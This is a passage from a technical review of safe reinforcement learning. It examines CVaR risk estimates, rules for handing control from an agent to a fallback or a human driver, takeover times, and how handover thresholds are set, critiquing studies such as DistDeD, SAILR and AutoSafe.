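Some CVaR estimates also rise when good outcomes vary more. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) trains a critic to estimate only the mean and variance of the future cost, and treats that cost as normally distributed. The CVaR at α = 5% is then the mean plus 2.06 standard deviations. For an action whose only uncertainty is a 10% chance of gaining 12, this formula gives a CVaR of 6.2, even though the action cannot lead to a loss. For action A, the normal approximation gives 21.9 at α = 5%, close to the true value of 24, but 27.9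 at α = 1%, where the true value is 100.

### Distributional Dead-end Discovery

Killian and colleagues set thresholds on CVaR itself. Their system, Distributional Dead-end Discovery (DistDeD), looks for dead-ends, states that lead to a bad final outcome whatever anyone does. It builds on Dead-end Discovery (DeD), a 2021 method that compares mean returns with thresholds.

DistDeD trains two implicit quantile networks on the same records. In the sepsis study, one learns the distribution of a return that is −1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, and the other learns the distribution of a return that is +1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise. Neither return is discounted, so a death counts fully however many hours away it is.

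For each possible treatment, the system computes the CVaR of both returns. It advises against a treatment if both values fall below their thresholds, δ_D for the death critic and δ_R for the survival critic. It flags the patient's state if, for both critics, the median CVaR over all treatments falls below the threshold. With the 25 treatments in the study, the median is the 13th value, so the system can flag a state even if almost half the treatments look safe. A handover rule has to depend on the action the agent proposes, but the state flag is the same whichever treatment comes next. The sepsis experiments tested only the state flags.

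The critics learn only from past records, so they may overestimate the return from a treatment that doctors rarely used in similar patients. To counter this, Killian and colleagues add a penalty to the loss to lower estimated returns, particularly for actions that the data don't support. They set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.035. Weights above 0.2 pushed the estimates so far from the true distribution that DistDeD identified risky patients less well than DeD.

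A CVaR threshold here is equivalent to a probability threshold, as in the earlier case of failures with equal costs, because the CVaR of the death return is −p/α for a probability of death p up to α. The main sepsis comparison used δ_D = −0.5 and δ_R = 0.5. At α = 0.1, accurate death and survival critics would both cross their thresholds when the probability of death reached 5%. DeD's threshold of −0.15 on the mean corresponds to a 15% probability, so DistDeD should flag patients earlier simply because its thresholds correspond to a lower probability of death.

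### What the sepsis study found

The data came from 6,188 intensive-care patients with sepsis at a Boston hospital, of whom 836 died. Each record covered 12 to 72 hours, with 42 measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure. The treatments combined five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of drugs that raise blood pressure. Killian and colleagues held back a fifth of the patients for testing, including 167 who died.

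DistDeD gave warnings 10 hours earlier than DeD on average. However, comparing first-warning times favours any rule that flags more readily, and a rule that flagged everyone on admission would give the earliest warnings. The survivors whom DistDeD flagged also received their flags earlier.

The next table shows the share of patients who received at least one flag. The last column shows the share of flagged patients who died, calculated from the other two columns and the number of patients in the test set.

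| Method | Non-survivors flagged | Survivors flagged | Flagged patients who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeD | 41% | 11% | 37% |
| DistDeD, α = 1 (the mean) | 58% | 16% | 36% |
| DistDeD, α = 0.5 | 77% | 34% | 26% |
| DistDeD, α = 0.1 | 91% | 70% | 17% |
| DistDeD, α = 0.05 | 95% | 80% | 16% |

At α = 0.1, DistDeD flagged nearly all of the patients who died, but also 70% of those who survived. A flagged patient had a 17% chance of dying, not much higher than the 13.5% for all patients in the study. If each flag had triggered a handover, most patients would have had at least one.

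Killian and colleagues count every flagged survivor as a false positive. This is harsher than the definition of a false handover, which depends on the risk at the time, not on what happened later. If a patient's true risk of dying is 20% and the accepted limit is 5%, the flag is correct even though the patient will probably survive. Hospital records don't contain the true risk, so the study can't show how many of the survivors' flags were mistaken by that definition.

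The results at α = 1 suggest that the critics' estimates were not accurate probabilities. At that level, the CVaR is the mean and the threshold corresponds to a 50% chance of death, so DistDeD should have flagged fewer patients than DeD. It flagged more, perhaps because the penalty lowers the estimates and training gave extra weight to patients who died.

These percentages all depend on the thresholds, so Killian and colleagues also compared the methods over 100 threshold settings. They plotted the share of non-survivors flagged against the share of survivors flagged and measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for random flags and 1 for perfect ones.

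| Critic | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean only | 0.663 (DeD) | 0.769 |
| Full distribution | 0.774 | 0.791 (DistDeD) |

The reported 20% improvement in detection is the increase from 0.663 to 0.791, a relative gain of 19%. Most of this gain comes from adding the penalty to the mean-only critic, and learning the distribution as well adds only 0.022. According to the table's caption, the distributional figures are averages over values of α, but according to the appendix they are the best values. Either way, the study gives better evidence for cautious estimates of unfamiliar treatments than for CVaR in particular.

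DistDeD also did well with little data. When Killian and colleagues trained it on a tenth of the records, its best AUC was 0.685, higher than DeD's when trained on all the records.

All of the warnings were generated retrospectively, so no doctor or fallback could act on them, and we can't tell from the study whether a handover would have saved anyone. By definition, no treatment helps once a patient reaches a true dead-end, so a handover would have to happen earlier. Killian and colleagues intend the system as an early warning for clinicians, who would make the decisions themselves.

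### Training with CVaR instead of stopping with it

CVaR can also shape the agent's policy during training. Yang and colleagues' worst-case soft actor-critic algorithm trains the agent to maximise reward minus a weighted penalty for the CVaR of future cost. The weight rises while the estimated CVaR is above a limit and falls while it is below. After training, the agent runs without a CVaR test or a fallback.

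They use a two-step task to show the problem with limiting the mean cost. Each move earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1, and the cost limit is 1.95. An agent that moves with 90% probability at each step meets the limit with a mean cost of 1.8, but in 81% of episodes it moves twice and exceeds the limit with a cost of 2.

They also trained simulated robots to reach a goal around a hazardous area, with a cost of 1 for each step inside it. The table shows the results of 300 test runs per method, with a cost limit of 15.

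| What training limited | Mean cost | Mean cost of worst 10% of runs | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| Mean cost | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| CVaR, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

The agent with a limit on its mean cost met the limit, but the worst tenth of its runs accounted for almost all of the cost. Those runs were worse than the worst runs of the agent with no limit. Only the agent trained on the worst 10% of runs kept the average cost of those runs below 15, and it earned the lowest return. Yang and colleagues trained each method only three times, so one bad training run could have changed these averages a lot.

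Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, replace the normal distribution with an implicit quantile network and average its upper tail, since they work with costs. Their algorithm also adjusts the penalty weight using the CVaR of the costs in recent episodes instead of the critic's estimate, because the weight would stay too low if the critic underestimated the tail early in training.

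The method had the lowest mean cost in seven of ten simulated tasks, including one where it tied at zero. In a driving simulator with a strict cost limit of 0.1 per episode, it had a lower cost than the alternatives, but every method exceeded the limit. These comparisons use mean cost per episode, so they don't directly show how much the method improved the tail.

A handover rule has to accept or withhold an action before anyone knows the outcome, so it can't correct itself in the same way at that point. It depends on the critic's estimate, even if past episodes help to set the threshold. CVaR training might still complement such a rule by producing an agent that proposes fewer dangerous actions.

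Hoel and colleagues use variance to decide when to hand over control, Killian and colleagues use CVaR to decide what to flag, and the other three studies use CVaR to choose actions or train a policy. None of the five studies tests the whole rule, in which control passes to a human or a fallback when CVaR exceeds the threshold.

### A tail learned for a different continuation

CVaR, like violation probability, depends on the continuation policy. Suppose a robot can stop and get a return of 0, or continue to a junction. At the junction, it can take a safe route that returns 1 or a risky one that returns 5 with probability 90% and −5 with probability 10%. An agent that maximises the mean return takes the risky route, which returns 4 on average.

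A critic trained on that agent estimates a CVaR of −5 at α = 5% for continuing and 0 for stopping. If a designer uses this critic to choose the action with the best CVaR, the robot will stop. But the estimate for continuing includes the agent's gamble at the junction. A robot that follows the cautious rule throughout would take the safe route there, so continuing is worth 1 for certain.

Hoel and colleagues make this argument with a similar two-state problem. The properly trained cautious policy always gets 1, while the policy that applies CVaR to a critic for the mean-maximising agent always gets 0. They were criticising a 2019 driving study by Bernhard, Pollok and Knoll, who trained an agent on the mean and then made it choose actions by CVaR. That study reported fewer collisions, so the method can help in practice, but it chooses actions using estimates for a policy the agent no longer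 follows.

The same error can cause false handovers, as in the earlier example of the robot near a ledge. A critic can also be too optimistic, which can cause missed handovers. For example, a critic that learned from skilled doctors would estimate risk as if a skilled doctor will deal with any complication, so it would underestimate the risk of leaving a less skilled agent in control.

This limits how freely a designer can tune the rule after training. Killian and colleagues compute CVaR from trained critics, so a clinician can choose α later. That is reasonable for a retrospective flag, which doesn't change the treatment. In a live handover rule, changing α has the same effect as changing Recovery RL's threshold, so a critic for the combined system would need retraining.

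Hoel and colleagues see an advantage in being able to change their variance threshold without retraining, whereas a CVaR-trained agent must be retrained for each α. However, their critic models the agent without the backup policy, so the variance can also include risks that the backup would remove.

### Repeated tests and the whole episode

Even with the right continuation policy, a CVaR test at every step does not limit the CVaR of the whole episode. Suppose an episode has up to 100 steps, each with a 0.1% chance of a failure that costs 100 and ends the episode. If the critic estimates the cost of only the next step, the CVaR at α = 5% is 2 every time, so a threshold of 5 never triggers a handover. But the chance of a failure during the episode is 9.5%, so the episode's CVaR at the same α is 100.

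A critic that covers all of the remaining steps solves this problem, but the handover rule can still be time-inconsistent, which means it can let the agent start and later hand over because of an event that the first estimate already included. Suppose a chemical process has a valve that sticks in 10% of episodes, and the agent's next action then has a 10% chance of causing damage that costs 100. At the start, the probability of damage is 1% and the CVaR is 20. Once the valve has stuck, the probability is 10% and the CVaR is 100. With a threshold of 50, the rule lets the agent start but hands over if the valve sticks.

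The later handover can make the episode's CVaR worse. Suppose the fallback shuts the process down, which always costs 60. Once the valve has stuck, this is better than the agent's CVaR of 100, which favors the handover. But the handover then happens in 10% of episodes, so each of the worst 5% costs 60. The episode's CVaR rises from 20 to 60, and its mean cost rises from 1 to 6. One of Lim and Malik's counterexamples has the same structure, but with rewards instead of costs and no handover.

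Whether this counts as a fault depends on what the designer wants to limit. A factory operator who runs the process thousands of times may care about the distribution over episodes and prefer to leave the agent in control. A doctor whose patient has just deteriorated has good reason to respond to the present risk, even if the deterioration was foreseeable. A test at each step serves the doctor's purpose, but its threshold doesn't apply to the episode as a whole.

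One possible remedy is to nest the calculation by taking the CVaR of the sum of the next cost and the CVaR of everything after it. Lim and Malik call this dynamic CVaR, and the CVaR of the whole episode's cost static CVaR. Dynamic CVaR can be too pessimistic. In the valve example without a fallback, it is 100 at the start, while the static value is 20. It can also be too optimistic. In a two-step process where each step has a 2% chance of a cost of 100 that ends the episode, the dynamic value is 64 and the static value is 79.

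Lim and Malik also show that the usual way of choosing actions by CVaR with a distributional critic can fail to find the best policy by either measure. In each state, that method picks the action with the best CVaR of future return and ignores what has already happened.

Their alternative keeps a running balance, b, based on Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR. When the formula is written for costs, the balance starts at the VaR of the episode's cost. After each step, the algorithm subtracts that step's cost from the balance and divides the result by the discount factor. It then chooses the action that minimizes the expected amount by which future cost exceeds the balance.

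In the valve example, b starts at 0 because only 1% of episodes have any cost. When the valve sticks, the expected cost above the balance is 10 if the agent continues and 60 if the fallback takes over, so this test leaves the agent in control and the episode's CVaR stays at 20. A handover rule could use the same comparison, though Lim and Malik apply it only to the agent's choice of actions.

Lim and Malik tested the method on a small three-step task, on simulated and real stock-option trading, and on Atari games. In the trading tests, it achieved a better CVaR than the usual method, especially at low α. In *Asterix*, the usual method did worse than an agent that ignored risk, both on average and over the worst 25% of outcomes. They caution that longer training might change the game results. Their theory covers cases where the best policy depends only on the current state, and even in those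 cases they do not settle whether training always converges to that policy.

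## What the fallback or the human can still do

A high risk score shows that the agent's action is dangerous, but a handover helps only if what happens instead is less dangerous. A threshold on the agent's own score does not measure the danger of the alternative.

Handing over control can make sense even when the risk comes entirely from chance. Suppose a parked van hides the pavement, and there is a 5% chance that a child will run out from behind it. No controller can change that 5%, but a car travelling at 50 km/h would hit the child, while one at 20 km/h could stop in time. A fallback that brakes early therefore removes most of the risk of a collision.

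A human may also know something the agent doesn't. A driver who has just seen a ball roll into the road knows that the chance of a child following is well above 5%.

Sometimes the fallback faces the same danger as the agent. A car on black ice may slide off a bend whether the agent or a braking routine controls it. The fallback can also create a new danger, such as a rear-end collision when it brakes hard in front of a lorry.

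### Comparing the agent's action with the fallback's

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, build this comparison into the handover rule. Their system, SAILR, hands over when

Q̄(s, a) − Q̄(s, μ) > η

where μ is the fallback and η is the threshold. Q̄(s, a) estimates the discounted probability of a violation if the agent's action a comes first and the fallback acts from then on. Q̄(s, μ) is the same estimate if the fallback acts immediately. The difference is the extra risk of waiting one more step before handing over.

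The next table uses invented percentages to compare this rule with a fixed threshold.

| Situation | Risk if the agent acts first | Risk if the fallback acts now | Fixed threshold of 20% | SAILR's rule, η = 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child may run out, clear road behind | 25% | 2% | hand over | hand over |
| Black ice on a bend | 40% | 40% | hand over | agent acts |
| Lorry close behind | 22% | 35% | hand over | agent acts |
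| Small but avoidable risk | 12% | 1% | agent acts | hand over |

The fixed threshold triggers a useless handover on the ice and a harmful one in front of the lorry. It also allows a 12% risk that the fallback could have almost eliminated.

SAILR's rule stops triggering where the fallback is useless, because no action can then look much worse than the fallback's. Wagener and colleagues see this as a benefit, since the agent stays free to look for a way out. But a human might still help, so a designer with a human on call would need to estimate the risk under human control separately.

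The critic is also easier to keep up to date than Recovery RL's. Its estimates are for the case where the fallback takes over after the first step, so they stay valid as the agent's policy changes.

Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system that can still choose an action when every option is dangerous. It has several trained policies, each of which proposes an action. For each action, the system adds the cost so far to the expected future cost, assuming that the most cautious policy acts afterwards, and rejects the action if the total exceeds a limit. It then takes the remaining action with the highest expected reward. If none remains, it takes the action with the lowest expected cost of all those proposed. One version met the cost limit in 34 of 38 benchmark tasks. Because the system checks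 expected cost, it doesn't limit tail risk.

### What SAILR guarantees

SAILR's guarantee assumes that the designer knows which states are unsafe and that the system can't leave them once it enters. The fallback must be safe from the starting states with high probability, but it need not be safe everywhere. The risk estimate must also be cautious enough to satisfy

Q̄(s, a) + σ ≥ c + γ E[Q̄(s′, μ)]

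where c is again 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and σ is the permitted error. In other words, the estimate can't be more than σ below the value that the critic's own estimates for the next state imply.

Under these assumptions, the discounted violation probability of the agent and fallback together is at most

Q̄(start, μ) + min{σ + η, 2γ} / (1 − γ).

If the estimate is exact and η is 0, the agent never takes an action riskier than handing over immediately, so the combined system is at least as safe as running the fallback alone from the start. If η is above 0, each step can add a little risk, and these additions accumulate.

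With γ = 0.99, the formula multiplies σ + η by 100, so a designer who wants to add at most 5 percentage points of risk has to keep σ + η below 0.0005. Wagener and colleagues used η = 0.08 with their neural-network critic. With that value, the formula's limit on added risk is at least 8, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. The formula can give a useful limit only for their experiments with η = 0, and only if the model was accurate.

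The guarantee does not hold for CVaR, because the proof adds expected costs across steps and CVaRs can't be added that way. In the earlier sticking-valve example, comparing the two options by CVaR would favour handing over, even though doing so worsens the CVaR of the whole episode.

SAILR is also meant to produce an agent that is safe without the fallback. During training, the agent's record of an episode ends with a penalty at the first handover, so the agent learns to avoid proposing actions that trigger one. This works only if the agent has at least one action in every state that doesn't trigger a handover. That is always true if the fallback chooses from the same actions as the agent, because the action with the lowest estimated risk can't have a higher estimated risk than the fallback's action. An external kill switch is not one of the agent's actions, so using one as the fallback requires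 an extra assumption.

### How SAILR performed

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots. The first earned reward for moving quickly around a circle but had to stay within a strip narrower than the circle. Its fallback was to brake to a stop. Over ten runs per method, all three versions of SAILR had fewer violations during training than the alternatives, and the trained agents were safer and earned more reward.

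The second robot, a two-legged runner, had to keep part of its body within a range of heights. SAILR again had far fewer violations during training. One version checked only whether the next step would take the robot outside a slightly narrower range. It had no violations during training, but the agent was consistently unsafe when it ran without the check. Wagener and colleagues suspect that in some states every action triggered an intervention, so the agent couldn't learn to avoid interventions. In this version an intervention ended the episode, so the test doesn't show whether a real fallback could have saved the robot. Versions that planned 16 steps ahead produced agents that were safe on their own.

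Most of these results depend on a cautious definition of cost. Wagener and colleagues used a cost that rises gradually as the robot approaches the limit, rather than counting only violations. When they counted only violations on the first robot, SAILR was safe in training and successful afterwards only if it had an accurate model. With a model that halved the robot's mass, violations kept accumulating. The gradual cost provides a margin for such errors, but the score is no longer a violation probability.

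None of these tests changed the trigger from a fixed threshold to a comparison while keeping everything else the same, so they support SAILR as a whole but don't show how much the comparison contributed.

### How long a human needs

A handover must also start while the fallback or the human still has time to prevent the violation. A braking routine can act almost immediately, but a person has to notice the request, understand the situation and return to the controls. The risk estimate must therefore cover at least the takeover time plus the time the manoeuvre takes.

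In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) collected 520 mean or median takeover times from 129 studies. Takeover time was measured from a takeover request or a critical event until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Almost all of the studies used driving simulators, and many had about 20 participants.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) gives the average of the 520 values as 2.72 seconds and the range as 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Much of this spread comes from differences between the tasks. In one study, drivers who had to brake for a red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.24 seconds. In another, drivers given a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds.

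An average also hides the slowest drivers, who matter most for tail risk. Liang and colleagues note that takeover times are usually skewed, with some drivers taking much longer than average. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) make the same point about the 2019 meta-analysis they co-wrote, and add that it measured how quickly drivers took over but not how well.

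Drivers also take over faster when they have less time. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues summarise found a mean takeover time of 1.14 seconds when drivers had 3 seconds and 3.04 seconds when they had 7. In *PADA-AD Test*, a study of a standardised takeover test, 20 drivers had 5.5 seconds before a collision, compared with 8 seconds in a previous experiment. They reacted faster and harder, and were more inclined to brake first. A short takeover time can therefore mean that the driver had to rush.

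Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took longer to take control if they were holding a device or doing a visual task. Drivers were faster if they had already experienced a takeover in the experiment, or if the request used sound or vibration. The researchers found no consistent effect of age.

### A takeover in seconds and metres

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 6 m/s². For speed v, takeover time T and deceleration a, the distance it needs is

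vT + v²/(2a).

The second term is 75 m, and each second of takeover time adds 30 m. In the table, the 0.2-second delay for automatic braking and the slow driver's 7 seconds are assumptions.

| Who brakes | Takeover time | Distance before braking | Total distance | Latest handover, in seconds from the obstacle at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking routine | 0.2 s | 6 m | 81 m | 2.7 s |
| Driver with the average time | 2.72 s | 82 m | 157 m | 5.2 s |
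| Slow driver | 7 s | 210 m | 285 m | 9.5 s |

If the system detects the obstacle from 150 m away, only the braking routine stops the car in time, with 69 m to spare. The average driver hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s, and the slow driver hits it at full speed.

Variation in drivers' takeover times is also part of the risk after a handover. If 10% of drivers would respond too late and crash, handing over to a driver carries a crash risk of at least 10%. If leaving the agent in control carried a risk of only 8%, the handover would increase the risk.

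Recovery RL's discount factors suit a fallback that acts at the next step, not a human. If each step lasts 0.1 seconds, the average driver needs a warning 52 steps ahead. With γ_risk = 0.8, the critic gives a collision that is certain to happen in 52 steps a score of about 0.00001. The designer would have to raise γ_risk to about 0.97 to bring that score above 0.2. The critic's continuation policy must also include the driver's delay, or the critic will underestimate the risk in the seconds before the driver responds.

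A warning can also come too early. Liang and colleagues report that drivers can mistake early requests for false alarms and may decide not to respond. They found that outcomes improve when drivers have some time to spare, but worsen when they have too much. They suggest predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer. Earlier reviews had proposed fixed values. One concluded that less than 7 seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver, and another that 10 seconds seemed adequate.

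### If nobody responds

At 30 m/s, a takeover request with 7 seconds' warning comes 210 m before the obstacle. A driver who starts braking within 4.5 seconds can stop in time. If the driver hasn't responded by then, the automatic fallback has to brake.

The system can extend this deadline by slowing down while it waits, as in the takeover sequence that Liang and colleagues describe. If the car decelerates gently at 2 m/s² from the moment of the request, then after 10.3 seconds it has travelled 202.5 m and slowed to 9.5 m/s, so full braking can still stop it in the remaining 7.5 m. This gives the driver more than twice as long to respond. If the driver hasn't taken over by the deadline, the braking routine does.

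In this design, the deadline for the human depends on what the automatic fallback can still do. The design works only if stopping is safer than continuing. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, and a drone that cuts its motors in flight will fall. If no safe fallback exists, the system has to avoid situations that only an attentive human could resolve, because the human may not respond to a handover request.

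### Giving control back

Recovery RL returns control at the first action that passes the test, which can be too soon. The robot in Wang, Yuan and Ren's study got stuck between its two policies this way. Noise in the estimate can also cause rapid switching.

A designer can set a stricter condition for returning control to the learner than for handing it over, for example by handing over when the risk exceeds 20% and returning control only after the risk has stayed below 10% for several seconds. If the fallback is a human, the system should also check that the human would have enough time to take over again. A driver who gives control back 4 seconds before the next hazard may not regain it in time.

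The Simplex architecture, an established design, uses the system's state to decide when to switch from an untrusted controller to a certified fallback and when to switch back. In the version used as a baseline in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the designer uses a model to calculate a region of states in which the fallback can keep the system safe. The agent acts while the state is far enough inside this region. Near the edge, the fallback takes over and steers the system back towards the centre, and the agent regains control once the safety margin is above the threshold again. This rule directly tests whether the fallback can still recover the system, but it depends on the accuracy of the model.

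### Blending instead of switching

Cao and colleagues' own system, AutoSafe, replaces most of the switching with a gradual blend. The executed action is

(1 − λ) × agent's action + λ × fallback's action.

The weight λ depends on the safety margin m, which is 1 in a clearly safe state and 0 at the edge of the region:

λ = (e^(p(1 − m)) − 1) / (e^p − 1).

The parameter p sets how late the fallback's influence grows, and AutoSafe learns it along with the policy. At a margin of 0.3, λ is 0.59 if p is 1 but only 0.22 if p is 5. At the edge, λ is 1 and the fallback has full control. As the margin recovers, λ falls and the agent gradually regains control. Blending also reduces the agent's random exploration, because it multiplies the standard deviation of the agent's action by 1 − λ.

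Their main argument for blending is that after a hard switch, the executed action no longer depends on what the agent proposed, so the agent gets little information about how to improve its proposals. Recovery RL's relabelling treats the fallback as part of the environment, but many different proposals then lead to the same result, and the critic can't distinguish between them.

The table shows average returns and safety violations over five runs per method on four simulated tasks. Returns are comparable only within a task.

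| Task | Hard switch: return | Hard switch: violations | AutoSafe: return | AutoSafe: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 384.5 | 0 | 477.7 | 0 |
| Regulating blood glucose | −124.0 | 0 | −131.2 | 0 |
| Flying a quadrotor to a goal | 17.5 | 50.0 | 740.8 | 0 |
| Steering a four-legged robot | 1,880.5 | 0.2 | 2,015.2 | 0 |

AutoSafe's advantage was largest on the quadrotor. The hard switch did slightly better on glucose, and the difference on the four-legged robot was small compared with the variation between runs.

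In another test, the fallback pulled the cart towards the centre while the agent's target was up to 20 cm away. With a hard switch and a target 10 or 20 cm away, the share of steps with interventions stopped falling after about 20,000 steps. With blending, the agent kept reducing its reliance on the fallback. Cao and colleagues also trained AutoSafe safely in three runs on a physical cart and pole.

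Blending two safe actions can produce an unsafe one. If the agent steers left around an obstacle and the fallback steers right, an equal blend drives straight into it. Cao and colleagues point out that a blend of two permitted actions is always permitted in their tasks, but a permitted steering angle isn't necessarily safe. They protect against such cases by handing over control fully at the edge of the region. They derive the blending idea from a limit on violation probability, but the weight they use depends on the safety margin, so the experiments do not test a probability threshold.

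### A wrapper that guarantees reaching a goal

Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2025), in *A universal policy wrapper with guarantees*, make the return of control depend on progress. Their wrapper combines a trained agent with a fallback that is known to reach a set of goal states with at least a stated probability. It records the highest value the agent's critic has given to any state so far in the episode. The agent acts if the current state's value exceeds that record by at least a fixed amount, ν. Otherwise, the fallback usually acts, but the agent may still act with a probability that shrinks over time.

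The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the critic's value starts at 0 and can never exceed 100, and ν is 1, the agent can beat the record at most 100 times. If the probability of an extra step starts at 50% and shrinks by 1% per step, the agent gets at most 50 extra steps on average. The fallback therefore eventually keeps control permanently, so the combined system reaches the goal with at least the fallback's stated probability.

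The theorem applies only in the long run. If the probability of an extra step starts at 100% and shrinks by 0.01% per step, it is still about 90% after 1,000 steps. So the agent controls almost all of a 1,000-step episode, and the theorem does not guarantee that the episode reaches the goal.

*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) revised the theory and tested the wrapper in four simulated environments, where it reached the goal in every observed run. Malaniya and colleagues state that the wrapper does not detect or prevent violations of safety limits. The critic estimates average return, so its estimate for a state can beat the record and keep the agent in control even if the next action has a small chance of a very bad outcome.

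## How the threshold is set

Tuning a threshold by trial and error, as in Recovery RL, is practical in simulation, where crashes do no damage. Other methods start from something the designer may already know, such as how serious a violation would be or how often an operator can step in.

### Weighing a violation against a handover

Suppose a violation costs L and a handover costs c, which covers the operator's time and the delay to the task. Let p be the violation probability if the agent acts, and p_h the violation probability after a handover. Leaving the agent in control has an expected cost of pL, while handing over has an expected cost of p_h L + c. Handing over is therefore cheaper when

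p > p_h + c/L.

With L = 1,000, c = 5 and p_h = 0.002, the threshold is 0.002 + 0.005, or 0.7%. If the loss from a violation is ten times as large, the threshold falls to 0.25%. It never falls below 0.2%, however bad a violation is, because a handover below that level would increase the risk of a violation.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out how bad a tuned threshold implies a handover is relative to a failure. Recovery RL used a threshold of 0.3 on one navigation task. If the score were an ordinary probability and the fallback never failed, that threshold would make sense only if a handover were 30% as bad as a collision. SAILR's η corresponds to c/L.

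This rule derives from the reject rule that C. K. Chow analysed in 1970 (not the Chow who co-wrote the 2015 paper on percentile risk). A machine that recognises printed characters can reject a doubtful one and leave it for someone to check. If the penalty is 1 for an error, t for a rejection and 0 for a correct answer, the machine should reject a character whenever the probability that its best guess is wrong exceeds t.

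A rejected character needs no further decision, but an agent that keeps control now may still hand over a minute later. Suppose the probability of a later handover is 80%, and p already accounts for it. The expected loss from leaving the agent in control is then pL + 0.8c, so waiting saves only 0.2c on average, and the threshold falls from 0.7% to 0.3%.

For CVaR, the designer compares the tails of the two total costs. A handover adds c to every outcome, which raises the average of the worst outcomes by c as well. The rule is therefore to hand over when

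CVaR(agent) > CVaR(fallback) + c.

With the same numbers and α = 5%, the fallback's CVaR is 1,000 × 0.002/0.05 = 40, and adding c gives a threshold of 45. The agent's CVaR reaches 45 when its violation probability is 0.225%, about a third of the earlier threshold. The threshold is lower because CVaR multiplies a small chance of a violation by 1/α, which is 20 here, but leaves the certain cost c unchanged.

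Once both probabilities exceed α, CVaR is the same for both, and the rule can fail in the other direction. It would leave an agent with a 60% chance of a violation in control even if the fallback's chance were only 6%. The derivation also assumes that the handover cost c is fixed. If c varies, the designer needs the CVaR of the fallback's harm and c combined.

One constant threshold for all states is an approximation, because p_h, c and L all depend on the situation. If p_h is 0.05% on a clear road and 3% in dense traffic, with L and c as before, the correct thresholds are 0.55% and 3.5%. With a constant threshold of 0.7%, an agent with a risk of 0.6% on the clear road keeps control at an expected loss of 6, slightly more than the 5.5 expected from a handover. In traffic, the same threshold triggers a handover from an agent with a risk of 1%, which raises the expected loss from 10 to 35.

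A constant threshold is good enough if the fallback works about equally well wherever the agent's risk is near that threshold. Otherwise, the system also needs to estimate how well the fallback would work, as SAILR does.

### Limits per episode and per step

A designer may instead start from a limit on the whole episode, such as a 5% chance of a violation over 1,000 steps. The step risk of 0.1% in the earlier comparison would be far too high, since it gives 63% over 1,000 steps. A limit of 0.005% per step is low enough, whether or not the risks are independent, because the chance of a violation during the episode can't exceed the sum of the step risks, which is at most 5%.

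Dividing a 5% risk allowance equally over 1,000 steps limits each step to 0.005%, which can leave some of the allowance unused. If 990 steps have a risk of 0.001% and ten have a risk of 0.3%, the total is 3.99%, which is within the allowance, but the step limit triggers a handover at all ten of the riskier steps. The system could instead keep a running total of estimated risk and hand over when the next action would take it above 5%. An agent that used up its allowance early would then have to hand over later even when the risk was tiny.

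This arithmetic applies to a critic that estimates the risk of only the next step. If a critic predicts risk over the rest of the episode, its score already includes the later steps. With a risk of 0.005% at every step, its score would be 4.9% at the start if it were accurate. Comparing that score with a limit of 0.005% would count the later steps twice, and the system would hand over control at every step but the last.

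| What the score covers | Threshold for a risk of at most 5% over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| The next step | 0.005% |
| The next ten steps | 0.05% |
| The rest of the episode | 5% at the first step |

All three rows assume accurate scores and a fallback whose own risk stays within the same limit. In the last row, the score may rise above 5% later in the episode because something the first estimate accounted for has happened, as with the sticking valve, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the first estimate was wrong.

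### Starting from the human's time

It can be easier to say how often an operator can step in than to put a number on L or c. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna et al., 2021) sets its thresholds from that frequency. The robot learns by imitating human actions, not from rewards, but its switching rule has the same form as a handover rule in reinforcement learning.

The system computes two scores, novelty and risk. Novelty is the disagreement between several copies of the robot's policy, each trained on a different sample of the human's actions. Risk is 1 minus the discounted probability that the robot will reach its goal, so it measures failure at the task rather than violations of a safety limit. Discounting also raises the risk score when the goal is distant. With a discount factor of 0.99, a success that is certain in 100 steps has a risk score of 0.63.

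The human takes over if either score exceeds its threshold. The user chooses a target share of steps at which the robot should ask for help. If the target is 1%, each threshold is the 99th percentile of that score over the states the robot has already visited. The robot regains control when its risk falls below the median and its proposed action is close enough to the human's.

A threshold set this way does not correspond to a fixed level of risk. With a 1% target, an excellent robot and a poor one both hand over control in about 1% of states. If the poor robot is heading for failure in 10% of states, the risk trigger must miss at least nine tenths of them. Lowering the target amounts to raising the handover cost c. Hoque and colleagues suggest a lower target at night, when fewer operators are available.

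Each trigger gets the full 1%, so together they can use up to 2%. In simulation, novelty triggered a switch at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%. A designer with a strict total limit of 1% would have to divide it between the two triggers.

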